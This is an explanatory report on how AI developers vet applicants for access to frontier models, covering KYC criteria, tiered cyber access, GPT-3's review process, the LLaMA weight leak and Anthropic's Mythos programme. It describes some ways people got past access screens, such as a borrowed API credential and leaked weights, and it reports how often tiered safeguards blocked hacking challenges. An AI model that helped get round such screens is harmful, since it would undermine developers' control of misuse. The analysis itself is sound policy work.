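# Screening applicants for access to frontier AI systems: criteria, independent review boards and the cost of over-strict vetting

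## What screening an applicant for AI access involves

Screening, or vetting, is the set of checks that the developer of an AI system makes on an applicant before granting access, and repeats afterwards. An applicant is a person or organisation that asks for access, and becomes a licensee if the developer grants it under terms. Most chatbot users face nothing stricter than a sign-up page. But developers now withhold some abilities of their frontier systems (the most capable models of the day) from the general public, because those abilities are equally useful to attackers and defenders. For example, a model that can find a hole in a bank's software could help either the bank or an attacker. Developers usually respond by offering trusted access, which gives verified applicants capabilities the public does not get, or lighter restrictions. OpenAI, the American company behind the GPT models,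 and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both run such schemes for computer security work and publish many of their rules.

### What the applicant is asking for

The word "access" covers five different requests, and a sensible screen for one of them can be absurd for another.

The simplest form of access is ordinary use through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on machines run by the developer or its cloud partner. Even for this, a developer may ask for identity documents. By April 2025, OpenAI was asking organisations that wanted its newer models to name a representative with a passport or identity card, according to heise online's *AI access only with verification*. Models already on sale remained available without this identity check.

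Other applicants want a permissive variant, a version of a model that refuses fewer requests in a sensitive field. In mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders got the same model with more precise ones. Specialists such as penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points, got a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the cyber safeguards on Claude models according to the licensee's tier, rather than offering a separate model. Safeguards for other fields, such as biology, stay unchanged.

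Early access lets a licensee use a model to look for flaws in its own products before attackers can use it. That advantage ends when the model is released to the public, so slow screening can eliminate it.

A company may also ask to give others access, by reselling it or by building a product on the system. The developer then has to judge those users through the company, which earns money by signing them up.

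Finally, an applicant may want a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. This is the only kind of access that the developer cannot withdraw. In the other four cases, every request passes through machines that the developer or a contracted partner controls, so cancelling a key ends access. A licensee with the weights runs the model on its own hardware, and although a contract can require the licensee to delete the file, nobody can confirm that the last copy is gone. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) draws a similar distinction for hardware: an exporter cannot recall a chip once it has shipped, whereas a cloud company can shut off remote use of the same chip at any moment. Weights seem even harder to recall than chips, since copying a file costs almost nothing.

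Withdrawal has limits in the other cases too. It stops future use. An attack program that the model has already written stays written.

### Know your customer, from banks to chips

Know your customer (KYC) is the practice of verifying who a customer is, who owns it and why it wants the service. It comes from banking, where governments use it to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended, requires financial institutions to identify their customers, assess each one's risk, examine riskier ones more closely, identify the people who ultimately own a corporate customer, monitor accounts after they open, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury.

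Egan and Heim recount a poor record. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split their money into smaller sums across days and accounts, a practice called structuring. Others hid behind shell companies. By 2022, complying with financial crime rules cost institutions an estimated $40.7 billion a year in the United States alone.

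Microsoft had already called for something similar in AI when Egan and Heim published their detailed version in October 2023. Their proposal covered compute providers, mostly American cloud companies that rent out chips for training AI models. No rule at the time required those companies to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require checks above a threshold of total computation, set at first near the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners and an outline of the intended use, and would report customers that matched a high-risk profile to the government. They would also share information so that a customer could not avoid the checks by splitting one large training job among several providers.

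That threshold would have caught only a handful of customers, each rich enough to spend tens of millions of dollars on training one model. Such firms can handle a demanding screening process. A developer that screens the users of a finished model needs a lighter one, because its applicants include volunteers and people working alone. However, the developer can read what its customers ask the model to do, while the cloud company in Egan and Heim's scheme would have seen only the number and type of chips, how the customer had linked them, and for how long.

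BlueDot Impact, which publishes explainers on AI safety, describes know-your-customer (KYC) checks both on developers who rent chips and on people who use models. In its example, which is easier to decide than most applications, a genuine security firm looking for flaws in a bank's systems may have the model, and an unknown entity in North Korea may not.

### Differential access

Banks use know-your-customer (KYC) checks mainly to keep people out. "Differential access", a framework for cyber defence published in June 2025, also aims to get powerful tools to defenders before attackers have the equivalent. It offers developers three approaches, which range from open to closed as the model becomes more dangerous.

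Under Promote Access, which is for lower-risk capabilities, the developer opens the model widely and may cut prices or lend engineers to help defenders adopt it. Under Manage Access, which is for the middle range, the developer sorts users into tiers. In the framework's example, a maker of a major operating system gets the model with minimal safeguards. A smaller security firm can use it to prove that a flaw is exploitable but not to plan a campaign against a named target, and everybody else gets the ordinary product. Under Deny by Default, which is for capabilities that would give a small criminal group the hacking skills of a nation state, only a select few get direct access. The developer or a government could still help other defenders by using the model to attack their systems, with permission, and sharing the findings.

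The choice depends on the model and on the applicant. The framework rates the model on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no cyber skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's rating is its highest score in any one area. The framework rates the applicant on maturity, meaning how well an organisation protects itself and how readily it can put a new tool to work, and on criticality, meaning how much else depends on it. An applicant can score high on one and low on the other. A water utility, for example, is critical but often has weak security, so it badly needs the help but is a risky place to keep credentials for a powerful model.

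The framework's term for the danger of overly strict screening is an "offensive overhang", in which attackers build or steal advanced tools while defenders still have no access to them.

The framework lists factors a developer can use to tell a top-tier applicant from a middling one, such as certifications, past incidents and ownership. Further research was still needed to write principled guidelines for separating the tiers, place actual organisations in them, and draw up specific KYC criteria for each group. This is a large gap, since these tasks are most of a screening desk's work. Anthropic's rules of October 2026 fill part of it for one field.

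### The steps of a screen

Those rules replaced a single level of access with three. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access is for penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

Screening starts with an application. Under Anthropic's rules, the owner or administrator of an account submits one form for the whole organisation, describes the team and its work, and cannot edit the answers afterwards. The scheme that grew out of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber uses a form called *Request Daybreak Access*, on which OpenAI warns that inaccurate or incomplete answers may delay an application or cause it to fail.

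The identity check comes next. An outside company, Persona, collects images of a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Passing this check does not guarantee access. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant reported that Persona had verified them, that OpenAI still rejected them for its scheme without giving a specific reason, and that Anthropic had approved them for its own at once. This is one unverified complaint, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not share.

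The developer then judges whether the work fits the tier and whether the evidence supports the applicant's stated purpose. Anthropic aims to decide in two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has made Red Team decisions take longer. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic reviews those applicants individually with the US government. An applicant who requests a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one in the meantime. The developer could also hand this step to an outside accreditor or to an independent review board with no stake in the sale.

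Onboarding time runs from application to first working use, so it includes any setup after approval. On most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator must still assign the approved access to particular people. Customers who use its Mythos models through a cloud partner wait about five more business days.

Applicants who are granted access must then follow the licence terms. OpenAI requires customers to warrant that their application is true, report any material change, limit access to their own staff and to authorised defensive work, and pay for third-party claims if they break these rules.

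Monitoring means the developer keeps records of requests and people review what automated filters flag. It depends on the hosting platform's technical capabilities as much as on policy. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support human review of flags, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers to the programme only if they have an exemption from data retention.

The last step is renewal or removal. The differential access framework suggests revalidating access regularly or letting it lapse when a particular job is done. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a grant at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund. Individual members of OpenAI's scheme who fall short of its account-security rules instead go back to the standard level of access, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for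 trusted cyber access* reported in July 2026.

### What a developer can check, and what it cannot

Developers rely on some mix of eight criteria. None of them measures intent, which is what the developer would most like to know.

Identity is the easiest thing to establish, using a document, a face and a company registration. But a criminal with a valid passport would pass. Checking an organisation also doesn't show which person there is using the system. One analyst pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that OpenAI's API check verified the organisation but not its individual users.

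To check ownership and jurisdiction, Egan and Heim would ask for the names, nationalities and addresses of directors and of every beneficial owner, defined as anyone who holds at least a quarter of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The screener compares these with government sanctions and export lists. People use shell companies to defeat this sort of check, and a backer who holds less than a quarter and exerts no visible control will not appear. An address in a suspect country is also weak evidence about the particular person who lives there.

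Reviewers need evidence to support an applicant's stated purpose. Anthropic asks a company's in-house red team, the staff who simulate attacks on its systems, for confirmation that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. It also asks for professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report. This evidence shows that the applicant does such work, but not that the next job will be like the last one. The commands used to test a client's network are much the same as those used to break into a stranger's.

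The benefit of access is what the world gains if the developer approves the application. OpenAI weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, and Anthropic wants applicants for its top tier to explain what they cannot do in the tier below. Market share and the number of dependent customers can serve as evidence, but they favour large, well-known applicants and don't show whether an applicant has the staff to use the model.

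Screening also covers whether an applicant can protect its credentials, the keys and logins that give access to the model. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest that it uses phishing-resistant sign-in methods, replaces keys at least every seven days, uses devices under its own control, limits outbound network traffic and runs background checks on staff. Anthropic's console enforces some of the technical settings and keeps a workspace inactive until it meets them, but Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for the background checks. Even good technical controls don't stop an employee who already has credentials from misusing them.

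Control over downstream users matters once a licensee serves anyone else. OpenAI limits Trusted Access to internal use and prohibits resale. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product. It will consider services in which the licensee's staff run the model and customers see only finished, reviewed work, but it does not yet take applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. It also caps the two upper tiers at 75 and 25 users. A developer can review a service's design from documents, but it can't see what a customer later does with a finished report on somebody's weak points.

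Track record is the criterion with the best public evidence, though a clean record is hard to tell from an empty one. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit in the CVE list (the public catalogue of known software flaws), full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident response teams), or a testing accreditation. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. Smaller firms without those credentials can still qualify, but they need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work.

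Consent to monitoring is the only screening criterion that keeps producing evidence after access is granted. It is also the one honest applicants have the best reasons to object to, because a security team's requests can contain client secrets and details of its own weaknesses. Some customers therefore want zero data retention, a contract setting under which the developer keeps no record of their requests and so cannot review them later. OpenAI does not include it in Trusted Access. Anthropic requires retention by default but lets organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models keep it for internal use. Competition encourages developers to be lenient about monitoring, since a rival can win customers by monitoring them less. Monitoring also catches misuse only after it starts, which may be too late.

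### Two ways to be wrong

A screen based on such evidence will make two kinds of mistakes. The first, wrongful admission, is granting access to an applicant who later misuses it or lets it leak. Suppose an accredited testing firm applies truthfully and passes every check, and one of its testers then uses the model to break into a company that never hired the firm.

A wrongful refusal denies access to an applicant who would have used it legitimately. Suppose a volunteer maintains free software that hospitals run, and wants AI access to search it for flaws. Her passport is away for renewal and she has only a temporary paper document, which Anthropic does not accept, so she fails the identity check and gives up.

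Asking for more proof makes cases like the tester's rarer and cases like the volunteer's more common, unless the new proof separates honest applicants from dishonest ones. It is also much easier for a developer to learn about the tester, because the victim of the break-in may complain and the logs may show who did it. If the developer refuses the volunteer, its only record is a closed application, and it never finds out what the volunteer would have fixed.

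## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022: case-by-case approval and its removal

OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it, through an API on 11 June 2020. Developers had to get off a waiting list before they could try the model, and then needed OpenAI's approval for each application before the public could use it. OpenAI removed both requirements in three steps between November 2021 and November 2022.

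At the launch, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. First, the revenue would pay for research. Second, most small companies could not have afforded to run such a large model themselves. Third, OpenAI could not predict what people would do with GPT-3, and it could tighten access to an API later but not to a published model.

### The waiting list

VentureBeat reported that the API was free for the first two months, but only to customers OpenAI considered qualified. The application form was short. According to Flowrite (2020), a start-up building an email-writing tool, developers described how they might use the model and added any first thoughts about benefits and risks. Flowrite's answer was about 200 words long. By late August, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applications.

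Flowrite's founders didn't want to wait for months, so they emailed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and several of his colleagues. They also photographed themselves with an affectionate drawing on a flip chart. They had access five days after applying. In an undated forum thread, *Open AI GPT-3 Access*, developers mentioned waits of a few weeks and a little under a month, and one who had applied in July still had no answer.

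A few anecdotes aren't enough to estimate the average wait, but Flowrite's experience suggests that applicants who knew whom to email could get access sooner. Knowing whom to email is weak evidence that an applicant is safe, since a spammer could find that out too.

Academics had a separate programme, which had also drawn tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020. OpenAI was admitting very few of them and giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

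### What the reviewers asked

In the second, more thorough screen, OpenAI's reviewers considered whether the company currently supported that type of use, how risky and open-ended the application was, what the developer planned to do about misuse, and who the end users would be. Open-endedness counted heavily because a product that let anybody generate large amounts of text from any prompt would be easy to abuse. Capping the length, restricting the product to one topic or having a person check the output made it safer.

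Developers filled in OpenAI's Pre-Launch Review Request form, summarising their product in no more than five lines and stating how much text a user could enter and how much the model could return. They also supplied a video of each feature, which had to show how the product handled at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI asked for a LinkedIn profile and a company website, but an applicant with neither could write "N/A". The reviewers mostly judged the product, whereas the schemes for security work described earlier start with the applicant's identity.

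In the developer forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, jkane asked whether safety mattered more than how original or compelling an idea was. An OpenAI employee confirmed that it did, and added that reviewers tried to send feedback with each refusal so the developer could fix the product. Another developer in the thread still couldn't tell whether grey-area uses were likely to pass or almost certain to fail. Tingiris (2021) advised in *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, that the only way to find out was to apply.

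OpenAI clearly prohibited some uses. A February 2021 entry in the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026) clarifies that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Developers in the thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?* read this as a ban on ready-to-paste text, and thought that a tool for reworking a user's own draft would be acceptable. According to an answer in another thread, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, open-ended chatbots were not allowed because users might become attached to them, misuse them or rely on them for medical or legal advice. By November 2021, OpenAI had also prohibited adult content because its filters could not reliably separate harmful material from acceptable material.

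OpenAI often attached conditions to the products it approved. Its *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) lists rate limits, user verification and human oversight among the safeguards the company required before launch. OpenAI's sharing policy still allowed developers to demonstrate an unapproved product to investors or at a hackathon if they made its status clear.

OpenAI said it typically replied to review requests within two business days, but some replies took longer. In the forum thread *Haven't received an email regarding the result*, one applicant was still waiting after more than two days. In *We submitted our app for review 3 weeks ago*, another complained of three weeks without a reply, even though someone from OpenAI had already signed in to test the product. People rarely post about replies that arrive on time, so these complaints can't be used to estimate how common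 long waits were.

### Misuse that review did not catch

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which GPT-3 wrote the next part of the story, was one of OpenAI's showcase applications. Its maker, Latitude, received early access in the summer of 2020. The following spring, a new monitoring system revealed that some players were using the game to generate sexual stories involving children, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

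Latitude built its own filters very quickly because it would otherwise have had to adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked much of the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company admits that it rushed the work and that false positives disrupted the game even for players who accepted the policy.

The misuse came from Latitude's customers, and nothing in this episode suggests that Latitude deceived OpenAI. A reviewer who studies a product before launch can't know what thousands of players will type into it months later.

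Jason Rohrer, a game designer, bypassed the waiting list by building his chatbot service, Project December, with a credential borrowed from a beta tester. Visitors could design their own bots, and one man made a close imitation of his dead fiancée. When OpenAI learned of the service in 2021, it required Rohrer to block custom bots, filter sensitive topics and install a tool to monitor conversations, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. He refused to install the tool and lost his access, NDTV reported. OpenAI was acting on possible misuse, so this may have been a wrongful refusal, though without monitoring neither side could have known for certain.

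By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not prepared for. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company had worried most about political disinformation but also found advertising spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, so reviewers had spent part of their effort on a restriction that inconvenienced honest developers for little benefit.

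### The end of the waiting list and of review

OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately, but they still needed approval before launch. OpenAI credited better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter. Its vice-president Peter Welinder called the rate of misuse "really, really low" in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). That rate covered only misuse that OpenAI had identified among developers it had already screened, so it was weak evidence about what unscreened developers would do.

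OpenAI kept reviewing applications for almost another year. According to the changelog entry for 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval, provided they followed the policies. OpenAI's App Registration form, which is undated but matches this rule, required them to confirm that they were sending end-user IDs. These codes distinguish one user of a product from another, so OpenAI could trace abuse to a particular user.

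In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer welcomed the end of "long delays", but another worried about spending months on a product and then finding out that it broke a rule. Prior review is slow, but it tells honest applicants whether their product is allowed before they have spent most of their money.

On 9 November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications. It planned to look for violations with a combination of automated and manual methods instead, which it expected to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction", according to text that a developer copied into *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

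OpenAI explained the change more fully on 1 March 2023, when a spokesperson told TechCrunch that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process" and that monitoring had improved considerably over the past year (*Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*). TechCrunch presented the change as new, but the changelog dates it to autumn 2022.

A high approval rate is a good reason to doubt that a review queue is worth keeping, but it doesn't show that the queue achieved nothing. OpenAI published its guidelines, so a developer who wanted to generate millions of tweets had little reason to apply, and other developers were approved only after adding safeguards that the reviewers wanted. The spokesperson gave no figures for either group, or for how much misuse OpenAI found before and after the change.

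OpenAI also relaxed some of its rules. Its *Usage policies* (2023), which took effect that February, required chatbots to disclose that they were automated systems. A product that imitated a real person needed either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated". Developers now checked for themselves some of what reviewers had once judged case by case. In 2026 OpenAI brought back prior approval for intermediaries, companies that give others direct access to its models, but not for developers who only build a model into their own products.

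### Whether review slowed uptake

Review clearly slowed some individual developers. Whether it slowed the spread of GPT-3 as a whole is much harder to establish.

In March 2021, nine months after launch, OpenAI reported more than 300 live applications, tens of thousands of developers and an average of 4.5 billion generated words a day. When it ended the waiting list in November 2021, it again reported tens of thousands of developers, a range too wide to show how much the number had changed. Its March 2023 announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, names several large customers but gives no total for developers or applications.

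Many of the tens of thousands of developers were only experimenting, which helps explain why there were only 300 applications. For those who did build something, the waiting list probably delayed them more than the review did. Flowrite took five weeks to go from first access to launch. Two days of review would have added little to that, while a wait from July to October would have more than doubled it.

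Comparing the months before and after OpenAI dropped its pre-launch form cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of ChatGPT, because several other things changed at about the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after registration ended, and it made the technology famous. Prices also fell. When OpenAI was still using the form, the largest GPT-3 model, davinci, cost roughly $60 per million tokens (the fragments of words in which developers pay for text). In March 2023 OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, for $2 per million, and it was better than davinci for many purposes.

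Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* explains that approval also helped OpenAI plan for the computing resources that an application would need. In March 2023, after the queue was gone, OpenAI admitted that its uptime over the previous two months had fallen short of its own and its users' expectations. If it had accepted every applicant in 2020, some of them might have got a service that didn't work.

DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, offers a partial comparison. In spring 2022 OpenAI was admitting 1,000 new users a week, a pace at which the first million would have taken 19 years. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), introducing pricing that summer enabled it to bring in over a million. DALL·E 2 already had more than 1.5 million users when OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September. Slow admissions had therefore held back uptake, but most of the growth came after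 OpenAI started charging and before it dropped the waiting list. Most likely, GPT-3 followed a similar pattern, in which screening delayed access in the first year and price, capacity and better models account for most of the later growth.

There is little evidence that the waiting list helped rivals. AI21, a competing developer, let customers run a demo or closed beta for up to about 100 users a month without special requirements. Beyond that, customers had to add a way to flag bad output. This screening was lighter than OpenAI's, but the rules are undated and don't show that anybody switched because of them. Some AI Dungeon players moved to competitors such as NovelAI and to open-source software, but they left because of the content filters. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, set out in 2020 to build open equivalents of GPT-3. It wanted a model that anyone could download, which OpenAI's API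 would not have provided even without a waiting list.

### LLaMA and the release of weights

OpenAI could experiment with its screening because it kept the weights. On 24 February 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Meta did not have the same protection, because it offered the weights for non-commercial research. It decided case by case which academics, public bodies and industrial laboratories could have them.

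About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta could still reject new applicants, but those it rejected could now download the model anyway.

In the Project December case, Rohrer also got past a screen by using somebody else's credential. OpenAI later shut off his access, whereas Meta had no equivalent option.

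The risk of a leak grows with the number of licensees. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 researchers and each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the files. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. With 100 researchers, it would be about 10%. A screen that is right about 999 applicants in 1,000 would be excellent for an API, where the developer can cut off the one bad customer, but a single licensee who leaks the weights can make them available to anyone, regardless of how well the screen judged the other 999.

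The leaked LLaMA models were modest by later standards, and in July 2023 Meta itself offered the weights of their successor, Llama 2, under a much looser licence. A developer with a more dangerous model might not be able to treat a leak so lightly. It cannot rely on monitoring after a leak, as OpenAI could with GPT-3, so it has to approve very few applicants or hold the weights back until it would be willing to make them public.

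## Claude Mythos: access by invitation

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Unlike Meta with LLaMA, Anthropic kept the weights, so it could still cut off anyone who misused the model. Anthropic picked the first users through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Most organisations had no way to apply, and security teams in general could not apply for a Mythos model until six months later.

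### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026). A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a video tool that many programs rely on, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic described these flaws only after the maintainers had fixed them.

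These claims come from the company selling the model, but outside testers were impressed too. According to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

Anthropic could have released the model with filters that block dangerous requests, but it believed no developer had filters good enough. A filter strict enough to stop attackers would also hinder defenders. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

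In a draft blog post that it accidentally made public in March, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In June, it estimated that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Glasswing was supposed to use that time to fix the most important software.

### Whom Anthropic chose, and on what terms

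On the launch page, Anthropic named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations because they build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the number of organisations with access at about 40. Anthropic later spoke of roughly 50 initial partners, which fits the launch page better.

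The reasoning behind this choice is that when Apple fixes a flaw in its operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who have never heard of Mythos.

Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits in total, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

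Anthropic offered two routes to people it had not invited. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access through the Claude for Open Source scheme. Security professionals could apply to the first version of the Cyber Verification Program, which was free but did not include Mythos and loosened safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

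That second screen could be fast. One researcher reported being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon (AppSec Santa, 2026). This is only one case, but it suggests that Anthropic could verify some defenders within hours while the list for its strongest model remained closed to them.

### From 50 organisations to an application form

The list stayed at about 50 organisations for eight weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries and including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most specific grounds for selection from this period. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

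An outsider could not have used the 100 million figure to predict a decision, because Anthropic did not explain how it counted the people affected, and "most" allows for partners below that figure.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported on 9 June that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Axios counted more than 200 companies and governments with access after the expansion. Anthropic was working on a formal programme to decide who would get later models, but had given no date for it. Without a form or published criteria, organisations had few ways to make their case other than lobbying. Their appeals were similar to those of Flowrite's founders, who emailed OpenAI's executives in 2020 to get ahead of the GPT-3 queue.

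In the June announcement, Anthropic said it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Even 200 partners made up at most about one in a thousand of that group.

On 9 June, Anthropic offered its partners an upgrade to Mythos 5 and released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 is a model of the same class, but it routes some risky cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model. Three days later, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 to selected organisations in late June with the government's permission.

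In August, Anthropic began running Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code and suggests fixes, on Mythos 5 for companies with an Enterprise plan. These companies could benefit from the model without joining Glasswing, and Anthropic did not have to vet each new user for direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A user who receives only a list of flaws and proposed patches cannot ask for an attack program.

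The "differential access" framework had proposed something close to this for the most dangerous models, where the developer would run the model on a defender's behalf. The approach still relies on customers scanning only their own code, since a list of flaws in another company's software would be useful to an attacker.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations on 1 September and announced wider access programmes at the same time. Liu described applying that day in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and let organisations and individual researchers apply for Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

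By then, the screen mattered mainly because it decided who could use Anthropic's models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic tests its models on 1,829 published flaws to see how many they can rediscover. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%, while Opus 5.5, which anyone could buy, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Mythos 5.2 took back the lead in November with 89.6%, at about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

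### What the partners found, and how much they fixed

Most of the published results come from Anthropic or from partners reporting to it. According to Anthropic's update, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release using Opus 4.6.

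Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had more outside checking. The model rated 6,202 apparent flaws as serious. Six independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as serious. The other 38% were either less severe or false alarms.

Fixing the bugs went much more slowly. By 22 May, 75 (about 14%) of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to maintainers had patches. Many of the reports were recent, so more fixes were probably on the way, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

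In October, Anthropic announced that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own open-source scans had added 5,500. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, just over 9,300 patches had been released so far, equal to about 7% of the flaws.

These totals come from only 33 reports, and the partners sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The 7% is therefore a rough figure. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic believes the true impact was at least five times higher, but this is an extrapolation by the company that ran the scheme. Two days after publishing the totals, Anthropic (2026)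 acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

The slow pace of repair affects whom a developer should admit. If people can already find flaws faster than they can fix them, another licensee who only finds flaws adds little, whereas one who owns the code can repair it directly. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed much of this speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The 2,100 patches are not directly comparable with the 75, which covered only serious bugs. Still, giving many code owners a somewhat weaker model may fix more software than giving a few the best one.

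### What exclusion cost

How much an organisation lost by being excluded depended on the work it wanted to do. A company that only wanted to check its own code could always use a public model. It would have found fewer flaws, perhaps far fewer if Mozilla's experience is typical. However, Mozilla was comparing different releases of Firefox and may also have improved its methods between them.

For firms that test other people's defences, the public models were close to useless for the most advanced work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that in October, Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten multistage hacking challenges, under the safeguards for each level of access. Without membership of the programme, all 50 attempts were blocked at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the lowest tier, four attempts succeeded.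 With Red Team Access, the tier for penetration testers, 34 succeeded and none were blocked. A small testing firm without approval was therefore competing against approved firms that could use the model for this work.

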